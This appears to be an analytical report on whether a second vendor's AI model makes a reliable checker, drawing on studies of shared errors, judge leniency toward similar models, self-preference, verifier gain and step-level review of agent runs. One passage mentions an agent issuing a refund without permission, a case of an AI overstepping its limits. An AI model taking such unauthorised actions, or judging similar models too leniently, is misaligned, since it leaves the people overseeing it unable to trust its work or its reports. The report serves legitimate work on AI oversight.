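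When Tieman and Markou also controlled for how similar the answers were in meaning, the last correlation strengthened to −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten sets of questions, but the interval excluded zero on only four. The test questions were separate from the open-ended requests, so similarity in the models' ordinary writing helped predict shared mistakes on other tasks. The excess of shared wrong answers fell by about half, from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 for those with the least similar.

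A correlation of −0.216 is still small. It accounts for less than 5% of the remaining variation in how the pairs rank, so the measure would often be wrong about which of two pairs shares fewer errors.

Similar writing style doesn't explain why models fail together. A model doesn't get a physics question wrong because of how it arranges its sentences. More likely, something else affects both its writing and its errors. Two models that learned from the same text, or from each other's answers, would tend to write alike and make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou compared existing models without varying either of these possible causes, so their results don't show which one is responsible.

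They also do not show whether choosing models with different writing makes a combined system more reliable. A buyer could use their method to flag two products that may be closely related. But very different writing would not show that two models fail independently, since even the pairs with the least similar writing shared more wrong answers than expected.

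## What a second vendor's check catches and misses

An escaped error is a mistake in the first model's work that the check fails to flag. If a buyer compares two models' answers, an error escapes only when both give the same wrong answer, but if the second model reviews the first's finished work, any error it fails to notice escapes.

### Comparing two answers

Let e be the first model's error rate, c the share of its errors on which the second model is also wrong, and s the both-wrong agreement rate. Then

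escaped errors = e × c × s

and the comparison flags a share 1 − c × s of the first model's errors.

Suppose that two models each get 10% of a set of four-option questions wrong. If they fail independently and the three wrong options are equally likely, the second model is wrong on 10% of the first model's errors (c) and gives the same wrong answer on a third of those (s). Suppose instead that c is 50% and s is 60%. The 50% is illustrative but close to the 57% implied by the Helm data, and the 60% is the average Kim and colleagues found on Helm.

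| | Independent failures | Correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| Same wrong answer (escaped errors) | 0.33% | 3% |
| Different answers | 18.7% | 12% |
| Share of the first model's errors flagged | 97% | 70% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.4% | 3.4% |

Nine times as many errors go undetected in the second column as in the first. A buyer who assumed independence would expect about one in 250 agreed answers to be wrong, but the true figure is about one in 30. An agreed answer is still much safer than an unchecked one, which is wrong one time in ten. Correlation also reduces false alarms, in which the second model disagrees with a correct answer, from 9% of questions in the first column to 5% in the second.

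Agreement can be much less reliable than this on real questions. Ding measured how reliable it is on hard questions, starting with a model's agreement with itself. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 265,000 answers in total, on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition. When the largest of these models gave the same answer to a GPQA question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. Asking the same model again is therefore a poor check on questions this hard.

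Ding then collected ten answers per question from each of three Claude models, and compared each model's most common answer with GPT-4.1's on 46 GPQA questions. Ding shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions to calculate the share of matches expected by chance, which accounts for answer letters that both models overuse.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Share that match | Expected share | p-value |
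|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same answer to between 48% and 63% of the questions. At least a fifth of those agreed answers must have been wrong, which is far higher than the 3.4% in the example above.

Each percentage rests on only 12 to 15 questions, so the lower figure for Opus may be chance. Six of the 46 questions were missed by all four models. On at least one of those six, all four chose D where the answer key lists B, so the key may be wrong. Removing two such questions would lower Sonnet's result from 10 matches in 14 to 8 in 12. The expected shares correct for models favouring certain letters, but not for some wrong options being more tempting than others.

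### Using one model to mark another

Some buyers want to know how accurate an agent is overall, and use a second model to mark a sample of its answers. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when the marker makes mistakes too. From each company on the Helm leaderboard they took the most accurate model, used its answers as the answer key, and recalculated every other model's accuracy. The result differs from the true accuracy by

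judged accuracy − true accuracy = (share of questions with the same wrong answer) − (share that only the judge gets wrong)

Suppose the judge gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and a weaker model gets 200 wrong. They are both wrong on 80 questions and give the same wrong answer on 50 of them. The judge marks those 50 answers correct, but it also marks the weaker model wrong on the 20 questions that only the judge got wrong, so the weaker model's score rises from 80% to 83%. A model stronger than the judge can lose more marks, because it is right on more of the questions that the judge gets wrong.

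Kim and colleagues found that every judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. In several cases, judges overrated weaker models from their own company even more. The researchers advise testing each combination of model and judge on questions with known answers before relying on the judge's scores.

In that experiment the judge never read the other model's work. Goel and colleagues ran a test closer to a review. They had 39 models give free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without answer options. Nine judges, all open models from Alibaba, Meta, Google and Mistral, then marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The same models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave an accuracy score for each model and a CAPA similarity score for each pair.

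Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, because models similar to a good judge tend to be good. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

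A judge from another vendor avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but this evidence suggests it would still be too lenient if it were similar to the model it judges. The judges in the experiment were 2024 models, and the effect tended to be weaker for the larger ones.

Two later studies found little sign of favouritism. In *User as Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 re-marked 7,700 answers that Gemini had written and marked. The two models' verdicts were nearly identical for every system on one of the study's two tests, and the rankings were stable on both. In *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), a GPT judge and a Claude judge ranked five systems in the same order, and the GPT judge gave Claude's answers a larger lead over GPT's than the Claude judge did. One of that study's judging tasks was to decide whether an answer described the same document change as a reference answer.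 A judge with a reference answer doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge, so it has less opportunity to repeat the other model's mistake, but a buyer checking new work has no reference answer to give it.

### Is a model too easy on its own work?

Models may rate their own work too favorably, which would be reason enough to use another vendor for the check. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated them as more correct than identical fixes attributed to other models. A buyer may be able to avoid this bias without changing vendors by starting a fresh session and not telling the reviewing model who wrote the work.

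Style also explains part of the preference. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek, given the same pairs, chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Claude tended to prefer the program with documentation. When the researchers put all the programs into the same style, the self-preference was no longer significant.

A harder problem is that a model may accept a wrong answer because it would have reasoned the same way. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open models on nine sets of problems. One model solved each problem and another judged whether the solution was correct. They measured the judge's usefulness by its verifier gain:

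verifier gain = (share of accepted solutions that are correct) − (share of all solutions that are correct)

Suppose 70% of a model's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 85% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 15 percentage points. If the verifier accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 6 points.

The gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Across pairs from different families, the gain shrank as the two models' solutions became more similar in meaning. Checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where verifying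 a solution is often easier than finding one. It helped less with factual questions, because a model that lacks the relevant fact can't recognise the right answer either.

These results support choosing a model from a different family, but that model could come from the same vendor, since Lu and colleagues count Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as two families. Differences in ability may also explain some of the gain. A weaker family's solutions contain many mistakes that are easy to spot, but when a strong model checks its own solutions, only the errors it could not avoid remain.

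*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found a similar advantage for errors that a model repeats every time it answers. A detector built on a model from another series caught more of them than one built on a model of the same series and size. But within a series, detectors built on larger models also did better.

### Reviewing with planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measures how often two reviewers miss the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and Song planted 150 errors across the 30 documents. A fresh Claude session and models from OpenAI and Google then reviewed them.

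Of the 150 errors in the main comparison, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two Claude reviews. GPT-5.4 found 29 of the 94 errors that Claude missed. However, both reviewers missed the same 65 errors, more than the roughly 54 expected if their misses had been independent.

The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from the change of vendor. On the 29 documents with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, not significantly more. An average review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, found 20% of the errors, compared with 27% for Claude.

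Song acknowledges several weaknesses. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three sets of reviews, and the main comparison used the best set. The documents were in Korean, but many of the Claude reviews were in English, so the automatic scoring may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. The raw outputs of the Claude reviews no longer exist.

A more basic limitation is that Claude inserted the planted errors on instruction, rather than making them because it misunderstood something. The experiment therefore shows how much two reviewers' blind spots overlap, but not how often a reviewer shares the author's misconception. Measuring that would require reviewers to check the author's own mistakes, as in Ghanem's proposed ratio.

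### Reviewing a model's own mistakes

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested review on mistakes the models had made themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 recent contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's, without being able to run them, and returned a final version of each.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
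|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Most of the improvement in GPT-5.5's programs came from having any review at all. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its 33 wrong programs when it reviewed them itself, and Claude fixed five more when it was the reviewer instead. Claude was also the better programmer, so those five can't be attributed to the change of vendor. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's mistakes than Claude did, although ten mistakes are too few to draw a conclusion from.

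A review can do harm, as the last row shows. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's correct programs, in at least one case by replacing a working method with a faulty one. The instructions contributed to this by requiring every reviewer to return a complete program. A buyer who asks only for a list of objections would get 13 false alarms instead of 13 new faults, and could dismiss them after running the program with and without the suggested changes.

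Comparing reviewers requires their false-alarm rates as well as their catch rates, since a reviewer that objects to everything will catch every error. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports both. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short programs, and an OpenAI model reviewed the ones that had passed visible tests. Hidden tests then showed which of these were faulty. One review caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight separate reviews together caught 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs.

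If 100 of 1,000 programs contained such a fault, the eight readings would flag 30 of the faulty programs and 144 of the correct ones, so more than four in five alarms would be false. The programs tested were hard cases because they had all passed the visible tests already.

Dong also tried a stronger model from the author's own vendor, and which vendor came out ahead depended on what counted as a flag.

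| Eight readings each | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Other vendor, serious objections only | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Author's vendor, serious objections only | about 4% | 3.3% |
| Other vendor, any objection | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Author's vendor, any objection | 59.1% | 34.0% |

The model from the author's vendor raised many objections but rarely rated them serious. Dong also ran it at a setting that made its eight readings nearly identical, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vendor. The same reviewer can look strict or lenient depending on its instructions. Adding one sentence that told the reviewer to look for what the visible tests don't cover raised the number of faulty programs flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56.

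Reviewers from all three families missed the same 57 of the 110 faulty programs. Two models that examined these 57 afterwards judged that the specification did not determine the correct behaviour in 44 of them. Another vendor's model can't recover a requirement that nobody wrote down, although it might point out that the requirement is missing.

### Agents that carry out many steps

An agent can deliver the right result but do something wrong along the way, such as issuing a refund without permission. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which studies judges of long computer tasks, warns that a judge may see that the requested output exists but overlook an action that makes the run unacceptable.

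*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated customer support agent. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. When the judge saw only the customer's request and that reply, it had the same text for these faulty runs as for the clean ones, and it flagged both equally often, at rates between 34% and 76%. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. The improvement came entirely from what the judge checked and required no second vendor, though the test environment was simple and real logs are longer and messier.

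Under Agent2Agent, the client normally receives the result but not the steps behind it. A second vendor's reviewer that sees only the result is in the same position as the judge that saw only the reply. For long tasks, a buyer may gain more by asking the first vendor for a record of the agent's actions than by paying another vendor to read the final report.

### Measuring and choosing a pair

A buyer can measure escaped errors on past work whose correct answers are known. The logistics firm could have both models process invoices its staff have already audited, and count how often the second model fails to expose an error by the first. This gives the firm c × s for its own work, without relying on figures from multiple-choice tests. The result also includes the effect of any undisclosed model the two vendors share, at least until one of them changes models.

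It is hard to collect enough errors to estimate how often the second model misses them. If the first model is wrong on 20 of 200 past tasks and the second model misses 6 of those errors, the estimated miss rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If it misses 30 of 100 errors, the range narrows to between 21% and 40%. Planting errors is an easier way to test the second model's general ability as a reviewer, but it leaves out the mistakes that both models tend to make.

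Reviewers differ enough to make such a test worthwhile. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) compared judge models from three vendors with ten people on the same 100 test cases. Anthropic's model matched the human majority on 99 cases, Alibaba's on 79 and DeepSeek's on 58.

Low error overlap with the first model is one reason to choose a second model. The link that Lu and colleagues found between similarity and verifier gain supports this, as do the large differences between pairs of models in the studies of generated code. But a weak model can have low overlap and still be a poor choice. Suppose the first model errs on 10% of tasks, and the buyer has measured two candidates.

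| | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 25% |
| Wrong on this share of the first model's errors | 40% | 30% |
| Same wrong answer on this share of joint errors | 70% | 60% |
| Escaped errors per 100 tasks | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Disagreements per 100 tasks | 8.2 | 30.2 |

Candidate Y shares fewer errors with the first model. Per 100 tasks, it catches one more error but creates 22 more disagreements that someone has to investigate. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an investigation and an error each cost, so a buyer should measure both the disagreements and the errors that get past the check.

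### Checks that use other information

Two language models that read the same invoices may misread them in the same way. A check is less likely to repeat their errors if it uses information neither model had or does something neither model did. For example, running a program's tests can expose a fault even if every model considers the code correct.

Dong compared an AI reviewer with fixed checks written in ordinary code. In one experiment, a program checked whether each number in a scientific report matched the results file and the log of the run. The program flagged all 49 reports with a mismatch but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in all three places. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25.

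In another experiment, a program checked datasets against the rules in their documentation. It flagged 92 of 140 faulty items and the AI reviewer flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, leaving 28 that both missed. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 26. By this measure, the program and the AI reviewer were closer to independent than Claude and GPT-5.4 were on Song's planted errors. Dong chose which faults to insert, so the overlap could be different for faults that arise naturally.

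For the logistics firm, a short program could confirm that every invoice number in the report exists and that the overcharges add up to the stated total. It could not determine whether fuel surcharges belong in that total. To settle that, somebody would have to read the carriers' contracts or give them to the reviewing model.

Human reviewers also catch some bugs that an AI reviewer misses. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 real bugs from public software projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the code was merged and missed the other half, which people discovered later. The best AI reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments. It caught 79.6% of those the human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so the human and AI reviewers together caught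 82.1%.

The 50% for people results from how Yang and colleagues put the collection together and doesn't measure how good human reviewers are. The combined figure is also probably too high, because the collection contains only bugs that somebody eventually found and so leaves out any that both people and models overlook.

The AI reviewers could run the code, but the Opus 5 reviewer did so in only 9.7% of its turns and a GPT-5.6 reviewer in 6.9%. Detection rates fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where the reviewer more often needed knowledge of the wider project to recognise a bug. A second vendor's model that lacks the same knowledge would probably struggle with many of the same bugs.

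### What a correlated check is worth

A second vendor's check can be worth buying even when the models' failures are correlated. Suppose running the second model costs $1 per task and investigating a disagreement costs $50. Using the first table's figures for 1,000 tasks with correlated failures, the firm would spend $1,000 on the model and $6,000 investigating 120 disagreements, and would find 70 errors, at $100 per error. With independent failures, it would spend about $10,300 and find 97 errors, at about $107 each.

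In this example, the correlated check finds fewer errors than an independent one would, but it costs no more per error found because the two models raise fewer false alarms. It is worth buying if an undetected error costs the firm more than about $100, as a mistaken claim against a carrier easily could. The firm would go wrong only if it treated agreement as proof, for instance by dropping its other checks because two vendors' models gave the same figure.

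Even a model's review of its own work can be useful. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for vulnerabilities in 89 programs they had written, all with proven security flaws. The models identified 70 as vulnerable. Because every program was flawed, the test could not measure false alarms. Still, the result suggests that models make many mistakes they can recognise, and a check can catch those without any independence between vendors.

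### Buying one stronger model instead

The firm could also spend the money for a second model on a better first one. If it replaced its current model, which errs on 10% of tasks, with one that errs on 3%, it would have as many undetected errors as with the correlated check and no disagreements to investigate.

The experiment by Xiang and colleagues supports using the best single model without a reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 alone solved 91.4% of the problems at about $0.23 each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer solved 89.7% at about $0.44 each. None of the reviewed combinations did better than Claude alone. Combinations that voted among generated programs were also no more reliable than the best single model.

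Newer models can also improve a review more than extra models do. In the data from Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 47.7% of bugs, and Opus 5, released about five months later, caught 71.9%. Using several agents for one review raised detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, while a prompt that encouraged more exploration raised it by 5.8% and cost about 10% more.

A buyer who uses a single strong model can't tell which 3% of its answers are wrong, a disadvantage that accuracy figures don't measure. When two models disagree, the buyer knows where to look. If a mistake would be serious, the buyer may want both the stronger model and a second vendor's check.

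A buyer who delegates work to a remote agent often can't choose the agent's model, only the checker. The checker's strength matters too. When Dong replaced the OpenAI reviewer with the stronger GPT-6 Astra, four readings caught 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty programs, with almost no change in false alarms.
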